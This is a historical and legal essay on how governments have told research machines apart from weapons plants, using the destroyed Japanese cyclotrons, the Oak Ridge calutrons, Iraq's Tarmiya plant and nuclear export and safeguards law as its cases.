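Coryell was wrong to blame MacArthur. On 28 November MacArthur's headquarters announced that a higher authority had specifically ordered the destruction and that its own officers had only carried out the order. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) also reports an American correspondent's comment that MacArthur took orders only from Washington. The State Department's note confirms this, and the Australian diplomatic papers' editors also attribute the error to Washington.

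Low traces the order to Groves's office. Groves asked a member of his staff to "secure" the Japanese cyclotrons, and someone apparently took this to mean he wanted them destroyed. The request went to the office of Secretary of War Patterson, which forwarded it to MacArthur. This would explain how Patterson's office could send the order without his knowledge.

A single misread word doesn't explain the whole sequence of events. On 31 October the Joint Chiefs had already ordered SCAP to seize atomic research facilities, which is more or less what "secure" means. Groves's request may have led to that order, in which case his meaning was understood the first time and the misreading came later, when somebody in the War Department had to answer SCAP's question about Nishina's permit. Or he may have made the request only in November, in which case he was asking for something SCAP already had orders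 to do.

The order of 31 October was marked "Eyes Only", so only named people could read it and nobody could copy it. Masaike suggests that such restrictions may have led officials to misunderstand one another as they drafted and passed on orders. This would fit the sequence of events, since whoever drafted the reply of 10 November may not have had the exact words of the earlier order in front of them.

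Low and the State Department describe different mistakes. In Low's account, someone wrote "destroy" where a superior wanted the machines kept safe. In the State Department's, someone decided to destroy them without finding out what they were. Both may be true, since a careless reader is more likely to turn "secure" into "destroy" if destruction already seems reasonable.

### Does a clerical mistake prove anything?

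If the cyclotrons were destroyed because a staff officer misread a word, then perhaps nobody judged them to be weapons, and their destruction has no bearing on how governments should classify machines. An officer could just as easily have misread an order based on a use test. Anyone who cites the Riken cyclotrons as a warning against capability tests has to answer this objection.

If nobody had misread anything, SCAP would have carried out the order of 31 October as written. Soldiers would have locked up the cyclotrons, and Nishina would have had to give up biological research that SCAP had approved two weeks before. The over-inclusive rule came before the mistake and did not depend on it. The mistake made the consequences permanent by turning seizure into destruction, whereas a locked laboratory could reopen, as the Japanese laboratories did in December.

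The mistake also went uncorrected for two weeks. The order of 10 November passed through MacArthur's headquarters to units in three cities, and several of their officers visited the laboratories before the work began. SCAP had an exemption for equipment suited to civilian use and had recently approved this equipment for medical research, but the engineers still carried out the order. Destroying cyclotrons looked like an ordinary part of disarming Japan, whereas an order to smash the X-ray machines in Tokyo's hospitals would probably have led someone to query Washington.

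Explanations from the time suggest why. The Manawatu Times connected the destruction with MacArthur's policy of eliminating Japan's "war potential". The Nelson Evening Mail understood that the Japanese were not to do research in any field connected with the instruments of war. Jiji Shimbun wrote that the equipment might promote warfare again. All three reasons concern what the machines might make possible, and none mentions Ni-Go, which would have been a much better argument for the Americans. The order made sense to the people who had to carry it out, given a vague enough idea of capability.

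There is no sign that anyone who understood cyclotrons reviewed the decision. Compton understood them, but the order contradicted his September advice. Patterson did not know about the order, and Fox, Kelly and Fisher arrived only after the cyclotrons had been destroyed. A physicist could quickly have told the War Department that a cyclotron doesn't enrich uranium. The wartime uranium measurements at Riken were a reason to watch the machines there closely, but hardly a reason to destroy them.

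The objection is partly right. The War Department never stated which capability worried it, set no threshold and overlooked the other accelerators, so nobody in 1945 properly tried a carefully designed capability test. The episode is evidence about a looser practice, in which officials condemn a type of machine because it is associated with a weapon and impose an irreversible penalty. A clerical error can undermine any rule, but it does far more harm when the rule already covers harmless machines and the people carrying it out have no reason to be surprised by a mistaken order.

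### What was lost

According to Jiji Shimbun, some 30 scientists had spent ten years on the two cyclotrons that Riken lost. The large one had worked for only about a year and a half, much of it under air raids, so its builders never completed the research they had planned for it. Osaka lost a working cyclotron and Kyoto an unfinished one. The soldiers at Kyoto also took 25 laboratory notebooks. When Fisher visited in February 1946, Arakatsu asked for them back so that he could publish the results. Fisher traced them to two wooden crates that had gone to a document centre in Washington in January, but Arakatsu did not get them back.

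Japanese nuclear physicists turned to theory, which needs little equipment. Sin-itiro Tomonaga, who had worked under Nishina before the war, held a weekly seminar in what remained of a university campus in Tokyo that drew about thirty young researchers from across Japan. Hideki Yukawa, whom Smith had seen at work in Arakatsu's laboratory in 1945, won the Nobel Prize in 1949. American observers still thought Japan had fallen behind in experiments. Smith returned to Kyoto in 1949 and found that Arakatsu seemed to have forgiven the Americans.

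Through 1946 and into 1947, Allied governments argued about what nuclear research to allow in Japan, and restrictions lasted until the peace treaty took effect in April 1952. Riken had a cyclotron again in 1952 or 1953 (it gives both dates in its history), with a magnet of the same diameter as the one Nishina started with in 1937. The institute did not replace his large machine until 1966, when it completed a 160-centimetre cyclotron that could also accelerate heavier atoms.

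## The calutron as weapons plant and as source of medical isotopes

In November 1941, while Nishina's staff in Tokyo were rebuilding their large cyclotron, Ernest Lawrence's staff at Berkeley took one of theirs apart to separate uranium. Over the next two decades, Lawrence used two research magnets to develop a weapons plant and then returned them to physics, and some of the plant's calutrons went on to supply isotopes to hospitals. A machine's classification can thus change greatly while its capability stays much the same.

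### Two research magnets

The calutron chapter of the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the bomb project published in August 1945, is now online as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*. It says that the staff dismantled the 37-inch cyclotron on 24 November 1941, after some weeks of planning. A week later the converted machine produced a beam from gas left in the chamber. A uranium beam soon followed, but the samples the staff collected in December were barely separated. By early February 1942, Lawrence reported good results.

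The conversion therefore took about ten weeks, which matters for any rule that classifies a machine by what it could be converted into. But the people who did it knew the machine best, and the result was still a laboratory device. Even in March, according to the Smyth Report, the calutron was very far from producing enough uranium-235 to matter militarily.

The Research Corporation of New York, a private foundation, helped to fund the first stage of the work, which the army was not yet paying for. The government took over the whole cost on 1 January 1942. A user test would have classified the first calutron as civil, because when the work began the United States was not at war, a university owned the magnet and some of the funding was private.

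Lawrence had also planned the much larger 184-inch cyclotron for research. His laboratory started building it in August 1940 with grants of $1,225,000, according to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory booklet *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*. He wanted to reach 100 million electronvolts, five times the energy of the laboratory's 60-inch cyclotron. When the war came, the staff hurried to finish the magnet, which contained 3,700 tons of steel and 300 tons of copper, and stopped work on the rest of the machine.

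Nearly all the grant money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, and Lawrence went back to it for another $60,000 to speed up work on the magnet. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes how he tried to explain the reason to Warren Weaver, the foundation's director for natural sciences, who stopped him. "I know why you want it," Weaver said, adding that if Lawrence didn't tell him, Weaver would have no secret to keep. Weaver shared his guess with the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, and the trustees took the two men's word that the grant was essential.

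Lawrence had the magnet by May 1942 and used it to develop calutrons until the end of the war. Afterwards he thanked Fosdick, saying that without the foundation there would have been no atomic bomb, but Fosdick wrote that his "conscience was deeply troubled". The foundation had paid for a scientific instrument, and a test based on design would have classified it as one in 1940. By the time of the extra grant, Weaver and Fosdick knew it was more than that, although the plans for the magnet were the same.

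After the war Lawrence's laboratory resumed building the cyclotron. The Manhattan Project paid $170,000 to complete it, according to Berkeley Lab's *Demobilized Physics*, and General Groves approved the spending as in the government's best interest. His office had also made the request that led to the destruction of the Japanese cyclotrons. The Berkeley magnet had contributed far more to an atomic bomb than any machine in Japan, so under a consistent capability test it would have been the first to be destroyed. In effect the Americans judged the machines by who used them, accepting Lawrence's laboratory but not those of a defeated enemy.

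The 184-inch cyclotron produced its first beam on 1 November 1946. It reached nearly twice the energy planned in 1940 because Edwin McMillan, one of Lawrence's physicists, had found a way to keep very fast particles in step with the electric field. His colleagues had first tried the idea on the 37-inch cyclotron, so its magnet had also returned to physics. In February 1948 physicists at the 184-inch machine detected the first artificially made pions, the particles required by Hideki Yukawa's theory of the nuclear force. By the time of the laboratory's booklet, nuclear physics took up 86 per cent of the machine's operating time, and biophysics, including work on treating brain tumours, took up 12 per cent.

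### Building Y-12

In September 1942 the committee in charge of the American uranium project met at Berkeley to decide whether to build a calutron plant. Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges both looked feasible, but each would need hundreds of stages, and neither had yet produced an appreciable amount of uranium-235. Calutrons had already separated milligrams. The Smyth Report argues that if one unit could separate 10 milligrams a day, 100 million units could separate a ton, so the only remaining concerns were cost and time. A calutron plant looked very expensive but certain to work and fairly quick to build, and engineers could add more units. The committee recommended it, and Groves authorised construction on 5 November.

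Planners wanted 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Y-12 Electromagnetic Plant*. In January 1943, before the design was settled or anyone had broken ground at Oak Ridge, Groves stunned his contractors by demanding the first 96 machines by July. The first production calutrons that worked reliably did not start until early 1944.

Y-12, as the army called the plant, enriched uranium in two stages, first in machines called alphas and then in smaller ones called betas. Both kinds stood in large loops or rectangles known as racetracks. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks* lists nine alpha racetracks of 96 calutrons each and eight beta racetracks of 36 each, for a total of 1,152 calutrons.

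The calutrons filled five alpha buildings and four beta buildings, surrounded by chemical works and hundreds of other structures. Groves, quoted in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *More production buildings and expanded operations*, recalled that two of the alpha buildings each measured 543 by 312 feet. He put the labour on the plant at almost 67 million man-hours.

By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $478 million on Y-12, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. This was a quarter of the cost of the whole Manhattan Project and more than six times the cost of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 through the decades* records 22,482 people working at Y-12 on 21 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

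Many of the operators were young women just out of high school. In Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, recalls that at Berkeley only people with doctorates could run the machines, but Oak Ridge had too few PhDs. In a week-long test, the women got more out of the calutrons than physicists who kept adjusting the controls, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Y-12 Plant* also reports.

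Supervisors at Y-12 had told the women who operated the calutrons that they were making some kind of catalyst. If an inspector had asked the women what the machines were for, they would have given an honest but wrong answer. A use test depends on finding somebody who knows the use and is willing to say what it is.

### From a microgram to 204 grams

A calutron works on the same principle as a mass spectrograph, which measures how much of each isotope a sample contains. In the late 1930s Alfred Nier, a physicist at the University of Minnesota, had one of the best mass spectrographs. *Alfred Otto Carl Nier*, a biographical article, describes how he worked out how fast uranium's isotopes decay, which gave geologists a way to date very old rocks. In 1939 Enrico Fermi and John Dunning asked him to collect separate samples of the uranium isotopes so that they could find out which one underwent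 fission. The small laboratory instrument was therefore useful both in geology and in the early research that led to the bomb.

A small mass spectrograph could not have supplied enough uranium-235 for a bomb. By the Smyth Report's figures, it would collect about one microgram in a 16-hour day, or 1.5 micrograms if it ran around the clock. At their peak, the beta calutrons, the final stage of Y-12, produced 204 grams a day, about 140 million times as much. Collecting one kilogram would take the spectrograph some 1.8 million years and the beta calutrons five days.

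This comparison slightly favours Y-12, because the betas received uranium that the alphas had already partly enriched, while the spectrograph started from natural uranium. The alphas also started from natural uranium, and they produced 258 grams of uranium-235 a day, though in a much less pure form. Their output was about 170 million times the spectrograph's. By either comparison, the plant produced more than a hundred million times as much as the spectrograph.

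A gap this large makes a capability test easy to set, because harmless and dangerous machines do not overlap in capability the way civilian and military lorries overlap in weight. If laboratory spectrographs and Y-12 were the only machines, officials could put the threshold almost anywhere between them without misclassifying either. Even a tenfold measurement error would hardly matter.

A rule based on capability would have to specify whether it measures the output of each machine or of the whole plant. At Y-12, daily output averaged about 0.3 grams per alpha calutron and 0.7 grams per beta calutron. A rule covering only machines that could separate more than one gram a day would have exempted every calutron there, although together they enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A limit on the output of a whole plant would easily have covered them. So would a much lower limit for each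 machine, but that would also have covered a single calutron in a university laboratory.

The increase in output at Y-12 came from much more powerful machines as well as from their number. The plant had 864 alpha calutrons, and each separated about 200,000 times as much as the small spectrograph. This larger factor came from the engineering that Lawrence's staff had done with the Berkeley magnets.

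### Isotopes for hospitals

By the end of 1946, gaseous diffusion had become the only process the United States used to enrich uranium, and workers had dismantled every alpha racetrack and six of the eight beta ones, according to the Department of Energy. Y-12 had only 2,440 employees by May 1947. The calutrons in the Beta 3 building and four in the plant's pilot building remained.

Staff found a new use for the surviving calutrons partly because of a wartime fault. *Electromagnetic separation of isotopes at Oak Ridge* (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2011) quotes a book in which L. O. Love, who later ran the isotope programme, described what happened. Other elements sometimes contaminated the uranium and formed their own beams, which wore away the inside of the machines. People remarked that a calutron would also work well for separating those elements. In late 1945 the staff put copper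 into two of the pilot building's calutrons and collected its two stable (non-decaying) isotopes.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme from the army in 1947, soon supported the work. By 1960 the staff had processed every element with naturally occurring stable isotopes at least once. They also separated a few milligrams of mercury-202 for the National Bureau of Standards, which wanted it as a standard for measuring wavelengths of light.

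Most of the medical isotopes needed a further step after the calutron, in which a manufacturer bombarded the separated stable isotope with particles, often in a reactor, to make a radioisotope. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *From Swords to Plowshares* lists products that began this way, including palladium-103 for prostate cancer, gallium-67 for finding tumours and strontium-89 for pain from cancer in the bones. Another is thallium-201, which doctors use to see how well blood reaches the heart muscle. Manufacturers make it by bombarding thallium in a cyclotron after a calutron has enriched it.

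Demand grew beyond what four calutrons could supply. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre near Y-12, had taken over Beta 3 in March 1950, and in 1959 the commission approved converting Beta 3's 72 calutrons to general isotope work. Engineers removed six machines from one racetrack to fit iron partitions that let them separate several elements at once. In each of the fiscal years 1971 and 1972, the laboratory sold more than $300,000 worth of just two isotopes.

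The conversion of Beta 3 changed its layout and power supply, but the machines still sorted atoms by mass and could still enrich uranium. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, some of Oak Ridge's calutrons continued to produce highly enriched uranium, and also separated isotopes of plutonium, americium and curium, alongside the stable isotopes. A capability test would therefore have given nearly the same result for Beta 3 in 1945, when it was doing the final enrichment of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, as in 1965, when it was supplying hospitals.

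A user test would not have worked much better. The government owned Beta 3 throughout, and the building stood inside Y-12, whose main business after the war was machining uranium for bombs. In the 1950s Y-12 also used a chemical process to produce lithium for hydrogen bombs. An official who classified machines by their site would have called the calutrons in Beta 3 military, even though they were the source of the hospitals' thallium.

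The material going in and the orders the operators were filling had changed. Somebody has to check both while the machine is running, because no data sheet records them. Uranium is easy to tell from copper or thallium, so an inspector who controlled the uranium and looked at the products could have answered the question fairly quickly. The Americans had reached much the same solution in Japan in December 1945, when they replaced their destruction order with inspections and seizures of uranium and thorium.

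### The end of the old calutrons

The pilot building's calutrons stopped running in 1974. Those in Beta 3 officially ran until 1998 but had been winding down for some time. When the National Academies' *Isotopes for Medicine and the Life Sciences* (1995) reviewed American supplies, the calutrons were already on standby and Russia was providing many of the heavier stable isotopes. Oak Ridge planned to run them only to replace its best-selling isotopes or to fill particular contracts. This was hard on researchers, who often needed tiny amounts of many isotopes that no one could sell at a profit.

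In August 2002 the Department of Energy decided to disable the calutrons permanently. According to its inspector general's audit, *Calutron Isotope Production Capabilities* (2002), the department considered them uneconomic and no longer needed. It expected to rely on existing stocks, Russian isotopes and other separation methods. But the machines were still standing in 2011, when the Y-12 National Security Complex described them as on standby. They had produced more than 230 stable isotopes since 1945, and American users were drawing down the remaining stock.

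The United States has since built replacements. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Stable Isotope Production Facility* describes a $27 million plant that Oak Ridge finished in 2025. The plant uses gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them, to enrich xenon-129. Patients inhale the gas so that doctors can image their lungs in detail without exposing them to radiation. The plant has special systems to protect its technology, presumably because centrifuges are also the usual way to enrich uranium. The government seems to have classified the equipment as sensitive and then guarded it, without giving up the medical use.

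Oak Ridge also has new electromagnetic separators, which work on the calutron's principle but can collect several isotopes of an element in one run. The Department of Energy's *DOE Expands Stable Isotope Production Capabilities at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026) announced in July that the United States could again enrich stable isotopes. One of the separators regularly enriches ytterbium-176, from which manufacturers make lutetium-177 for cancer treatment. The same run can yield ytterbium-171 for atomic clocks and quantum computers. A larger centre is under construction, and the laboratory expects to open it in phases from 2028.

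### Iraq's calutrons

For many years Beta 3 and a plant at Sverdlovsk in Russia were the only two places that separated isotopes electromagnetically on a production scale, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Beta 3 at Y-12*. In 1991 international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been building another such plant to enrich uranium.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It assigned inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already checked civil nuclear programmes around the world. Iraq's first declarations did not mention enrichment. Inspectors then found evidence of calutrons, and in July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had been working on them and on other enrichment methods since the 1980s.

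The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq had planned to install about 90 separators there, but only eight were working when the war began in January 1991. In July Iraq declared that it had produced about half a kilogram of uranium, enriched on average to roughly 4 per cent, which is suitable for reactor fuel but far too low for a bomb. That amount contained about 20 grams of uranium-235, a tenth of what Y-12's final stage had produced in a day. The inspectors estimated that the completed plant could have made up to about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, an amount Y-12 at its peak produced in less than eleven weeks.

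The Iraqi machines had achieved almost nothing, so an official with only the output figures might reasonably have taken Tarmiya for a research project. The inspectors needed to know the plans to see that the finished plant could have worked as a weapons factory.

Foreign governments had paid little attention to calutrons mainly because they considered them obsolete. The United States had stopped enriching uranium this way in 1946, after building a plant that used enormous amounts of electricity and employed more than 22,000 people. Gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper, and centrifuges later proved cheaper still. Intelligence analysts expected a country that wanted a bomb to try one of these newer methods, and suppliers of nuclear equipment concentrated on them in their export lists. The Smyth Report had also explained the calutron's principle to the public in 1945, although it left out most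 of the technical detail, and the United States later declassified much of the rest.

A method is obsolete only if a better one is available. Calutrons cost too much for a company that has to match its competitors' prices for reactor fuel, but a government that wants a few bombs and can't easily buy centrifuges may accept a process that costs many times more. The analysts had judged the calutron by its efficiency, which had fallen far behind that of newer methods, although the machine could still enrich uranium as well as it had in 1945.

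The agency's routine inspections could not make up for this, because in the 1980s its inspectors normally visited only the sites and materials that a country had declared. They regularly checked Iraq's reactor fuel but did not visit Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared.

After Iraq's admission, the inspectors supervised the destruction of the remaining calutron equipment and of key buildings at Tarmiya. By then they had examined the parts, analysed samples and questioned the people who had built the machines. Iraq had designed these calutrons to enrich uranium and used them only for that, so judging them by design or use gave the same result as judging them by capability.

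## How nuclear law separates research machines from weapons plants

On 29 April 1946, five months after American engineers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, the Allied commanders in Germany signed a law that would probably have saved the machines had it applied in Japan. This was Law No. 25 of the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly governed Germany. The commanders tried to separate research installations from military ones by size and construction. Within months, American lawmakers had found a better measure, the amount of bomb material a machine could produce.

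### The research law for Germany

The Control Council law *Control of Scientific Research* required the destruction or removal of equipment "of a purely military character". Germans could keep using equipment with a possible peacetime application if the military government gave permission. A dual-use machine such as a cyclotron is not purely military, so this provision gave no grounds for destroying one. SCAP's instructions of September 1945 had contained a similar exemption, but the War Department overrode it.

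The law distinguished applied from fundamental research. It banned applied research on any mainly military subject and on a list of others, including applied nuclear physics, rockets and ship construction. Fundamental research meant exploratory work directed towards new knowledge, and Germans could do it even in nuclear physics unless it was mainly military. This part of the law is a use test, because the same measurement on the same machine could be fundamental or applied depending on what the physicist wanted it for.

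Besides judging research by its purpose, the Control Council barred fundamental research if the installations it needed would be valuable to military applied research "on account of their size or their special or peculiar construction". The mention of size makes this partly a test of capability, and the mention of construction makes it partly a test of design. The drafters presumably saw that a physicist with peaceful aims could still build something that a later government would find useful for weapons.

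They gave no number for size, and "valuable" is a vague word. A small cyclotron that makes tracers for biologists would surely have passed, and a building full of calutrons would have failed. Riken's large cyclotron falls between them. Its size gave it a strong beam, useful for measuring how uranium splits, and a strict official could have called that valuable to a weapons project. The commander of each occupation zone would have had to decide such cases himself.

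He would at least have had plenty of information. Laboratories needed his authorisation to operate, and he could inspect them. The Control Council (1946) also required a technical report every four months, detailed enough for competent people to verify the results. The report had to state each project's possible applied uses and source of funds. Laboratories also had to list all their equipment on demand. Scientists who wanted to do fundamental research on a subject from the banned applied list had to describe the work and its potential in writing before they began. The Control Council (1946) set penalties of prison, or death in serious cases, for violators.

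The law's criteria for people were mainly political. It required the dismissal of senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis, but past work on weapons was not in itself a reason for dismissal. Laboratories in the American zone filed the required applications, reports and equipment lists for 1946 to 1948, according to the CIA's record of the collection, *Research Establishments*. The Occupation Statute for West Germany, printed in the Federal Register (1949), still reserved powers over scientific research related to disarmament.

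### The same words for Japan

In December 1946 the American government proposed the same rule for Japan. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee, which coordinated occupation policy, copied the German rule's wording on size and special construction in *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), and took over its definition of fundamental research almost word for word. The committee added exceptions that allowed Japanese scientists to produce "minute quantities" of fissionable material for fundamental research or teaching, and to separate its isotopes in such quantities for fundamental research only. It also wanted to ban power plants "which might easily be converted to warlike purposes", so it counted some conversions as part of a machine's capability, but it didn't say how easy a conversion had to be.

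According to Tanaka, besides making amends for the cyclotrons, American officials wanted a rule they could publish, because Japanese physicists could hardly obey secret orders. If basic research was to remain banned, they wanted the Allies to share the responsibility. They also saw no good reason to forbid research in Japan that they allowed in Germany, where wartime bomb research had got much further.

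The decision lay with the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven countries that set occupation policy for Japan. The Americans had proposed a simpler version there on 9 August 1946 but withdrew it when other delegates objected. The American delegate could not explain why Washington was proposing it then. Australia, China, New Zealand, the Philippines and the Soviet Union all opposed the December version at a meeting on 7 January 1947, according to a cable from Australia's Embassy in Washington (1947).

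The Americans then said that they mainly wanted a joint decision and would not insist on its content. A group from Australia, China and the United States drafted a new text, which the commission adopted unanimously on 30 January. The text prohibited all atomic energy research in Japan, "of either a fundamental or applied nature". The main exception was for mining and refining radioactive materials for authorised purposes, such as radium for medicine. This needed SCAP's approval each time. SCAP again asked Washington to allow basic research, but the United States never raised the question again with the commission.

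A criterion that the Allies had accepted for Germany was therefore unacceptable for Japan, although nobody had shown that a Japanese cyclotron could do more than a German one. The Chinese delegation based its judgment on who would use the machines. It argued that even basic research in Japan would be dangerous because the Japanese army had experimented on Chinese people during the war.

The Soviet delegation also argued that circumstances had changed since the Control Council adopted Law No. 25, which predated the United Nations negotiations on international control of atomic energy that began in June 1946. But the negotiations concerned Germany as much as Japan, and German laboratories continued to report under the old law. Tanaka thinks the Soviet government also feared that the Americans would draw Japan into their own atomic research, another worry about who would use the machines. A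 test based on who will use the machines can be reasonable when a government has just fought a war of aggression, but it is hard to end because no change to a laboratory can satisfy it. Even New Zealand, one of the opponents, came to think that a complete ban on basic nuclear physics was unrealistic for any length of time.

### How much could it make, and how fast?

By then the United States had a more exact rule at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the only lawful owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Section 4(c)(1) exempted a facility if it was useful for research and if, in the commission's opinion, its "potential production rate" was too low to yield enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

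The first condition excludes very little, because almost any such facility is useful for some kind of research. The second is a capability test, and it works much better than a general reference to size because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. With less, too many neutrons escape through the surface without splitting another atom, and the chain reaction dies out, so a tenth of the necessary material does not make a bomb with a tenth of the power.

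Let $M$ be the amount needed for a weapon, $T$ the reasonable period and $r$ the fastest rate at which the facility could produce. The facility can stay in private hands if

$$rT < M, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{M}{T}.$$

Congress gave no figure for $M$ or $T$, presumably in part because the amount in a bomb was still secret. Suppose $M$ is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, a figure international inspectors use today, and $T$ is one year. The threshold is then about 68 grams a day. At the average rate of the calutrons in Y-12's final stage, one machine would need almost a century to produce 25 kilograms, while the whole stage needed about four months. If the commission had doubled either $M$ or $T$, the law would still have exempted the single calutron and covered Y-12.

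The word "potential" matters because an owner can run a plant slowly. A test of actual output would have exempted Y-12 whenever it was idle. It is less clear whether "potential" covers machines the owner has not yet installed, which was the problem with Iraq's half-built plant at Tarmiya. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), an American plan for an international authority, dealt with conversion more directly. It counted an activity as dangerous if the installation could help solve one of the main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations.

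Someone could also have tried to evade the production test by building many small facilities, each below the threshold. Congress prevented this by controlling the product as well. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including whatever a private researcher made in an exempt laboratory, and compensated the researcher. It could lend material for research or medical treatment, but only in amounts too small for any applicant to build a weapon. It had to take the material back if the applicant used it in a way the application had not disclosed.

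The Act therefore applied a capability test to machines, a quantity limit to materials and a use test to the people who borrowed them. The quantity limit was arguably the most important. *The McMahon Act*, a National Academies Press text titled with the Act's popular name, describes the Act as focused on safeguarding materials. The Atomic Energy Commission also began with materials. It reported in mid-1947 that its first formal regulation, in force since March, controlled transfers of uranium and thorium. It was only starting to draft a regulation for production machinery, and meanwhile relied on manufacturers and ordinary export controls to keep such machinery in the country.

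A cyclotron can produce plutonium, so on a literal reading it counted as a facility for producing fissionable material. But it makes only trace amounts, so the Riken machines would have been far below any plausible threshold. Congress passed this rule less than nine months after the War Department ordered them destroyed.

The production test leaves out the knowledge that a cyclotron can contribute. Berkeley's cyclotron had helped to show, with a tiny amount of plutonium, that the element could fuel a bomb. Such knowledge hardly mattered for the United States in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote that fundamental nuclear research was "not now a necessary step" towards a bomb, because bombs and reactors had passed from research into development. But a country without a bomb still had measurements to make. This is the best case for the stricter rule in Japan, although the Americans had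 already published a good deal of the physics in the Smyth Report.

### The 1954 Act and a medical isotope plant

Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* so that private companies could own nuclear plants under licence. The Act kept the production-rate exemption for research facilities nearly unchanged and added one for licensed plants. It defined a "production facility" as equipment that the commission determined by rule to be capable of producing enough special nuclear material (the new name for fissionable material) "to be of significance to the common defense and security". Equipment could also qualify if the way it produced the material affected public health and safety.

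Congress used a capability test for the plant but a design test for its components, covering important parts "especially designed" for such equipment. A capability test would have worked badly for parts, since a pump or a valve produces no plutonium on its own. The same list of definitions uses a third test for an atomic weapon, the principal purpose of the device.

The 1954 Act also dropped the old limit on how much material a user could have. Instead, it required the commission to distribute material on terms that barred users from building a weapon. Congress presumably made this change because a power reactor needs far more uranium-235 than a bomb does, even though the uranium in its fuel is usually too dilute for one. The quantity limit suited laboratories but would have made nuclear power impossible. By November 1998 Congress had also repealed the requirement that the government own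 all the material, but it had kept the section on production facilities.

SHINE Medical Technologies tested these definitions with a plant it planned in Janesville, Wisconsin, to make molybdenum-99 for medical imaging. Each of the plant's eight units would combine an accelerator with a tank of uranium solution. Neutrons from the accelerator would split uranium atoms, and molybdenum-99 would be among the fragments. The tank would hold too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction by itself.

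The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited civil licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, explained in the Federal Register (2014) why SHINE's units were neither production nor utilization facilities under its regulations. Those regulations had narrowed the Act's broad capability test to tests of design and use. They defined a production facility as a reactor "designed or used primarily" to form plutonium or uranium-233, or a plant designed or used to separate plutonium isotopes or process irradiated nuclear material. SHINE's units did not qualify because they were designed to split uranium for medical isotopes. They were not utilization facilities either, because the regulations limited that category to reactors, which must sustain a chain reaction.

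In 2012 the staff told the commissioners that they could license the whole plant as a production facility. They changed their minds only when the application showed that the units were separate from the part of the plant that extracted the isotopes. That part counted as a production facility because it processed irradiated uranium, so part of a plant for hospital isotopes received the same legal label as a plant that recovers plutonium for bombs. The label caused little harm because it led only to a licensing review.

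The commission amended the definition of a utilization facility to include the accelerator units by docket number. It wanted to review them much as it reviews research reactors, because they would generate comparable heat and could have similar accidents, such as a loss of coolant. The classification was about safety and did not imply that the units were of any use for weapons. State governments normally regulate accelerators, but the commission took responsibility for these because they were integral to the units.

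The regulator deliberately wrote the rule for one applicant and would consider any similar plant separately. It feared that a general definition could include machines that the states or other regulations already covered well. This approach avoids almost all over-inclusion, but only a regulator with few applicants and plenty of time can use it.

### What suppliers have to check

Domestic law could not control a machine after it left the country. India showed this in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor was a research machine, as everyone had called it, but it could also make enough plutonium for a weapon in a reasonable time. Under the legal test the United States adopted in 1946, it would have counted as a weapons-capable plant from the start.

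The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published guidelines with a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for international inspection in the receiving country. The list covers nuclear material, reactors and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or processing such material. That phrase, from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, sets a design test. "Prepared" extends the test to ordinary equipment that somebody has adapted, so the rule can cover a machine whose original model was made for a dairy.

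A patient buyer can get around a design test of this kind, because many parts of an enrichment plant are also useful in chemical works or aircraft factories. Iraq had bought a good deal of such equipment on the open market. In 1992 the suppliers added a second list for dual-use goods, many of which it defines by performance. For example, it covers machine tools that can cut metal to within a stated precision.

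Electromagnetic separators, the calutron's descendants, appear on both lists. The trigger list covers those especially designed or prepared for uranium. The dual-use list covers separators with a sufficiently strong beam, and expressly includes those that enrich stable isotopes. Export controls can therefore apply to a separator built only for hospital isotopes because of its performance, although the trigger list would not cover it. The suppliers have in effect accepted that such a machine could enrich uranium, as the surviving calutrons at Oak Ridge could.

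Being on the dual-use list does not make a machine military. The machine's performance determines whether the exporting government has to review a sale. The government must then decide whether to approve the sale based on the stated end use, the buyer and the risk that somebody will divert the machine to a weapons programme.

### Counting the material

The inspections that the trigger list demands are the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Its system of safeguards mostly avoids classifying machines. A country with a comprehensive agreement declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. For each part of a plant they compare the records with what is there:

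$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

If a store begins the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 10 and ships 15, it should hold 35 at the end. If the inspectors find 34, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

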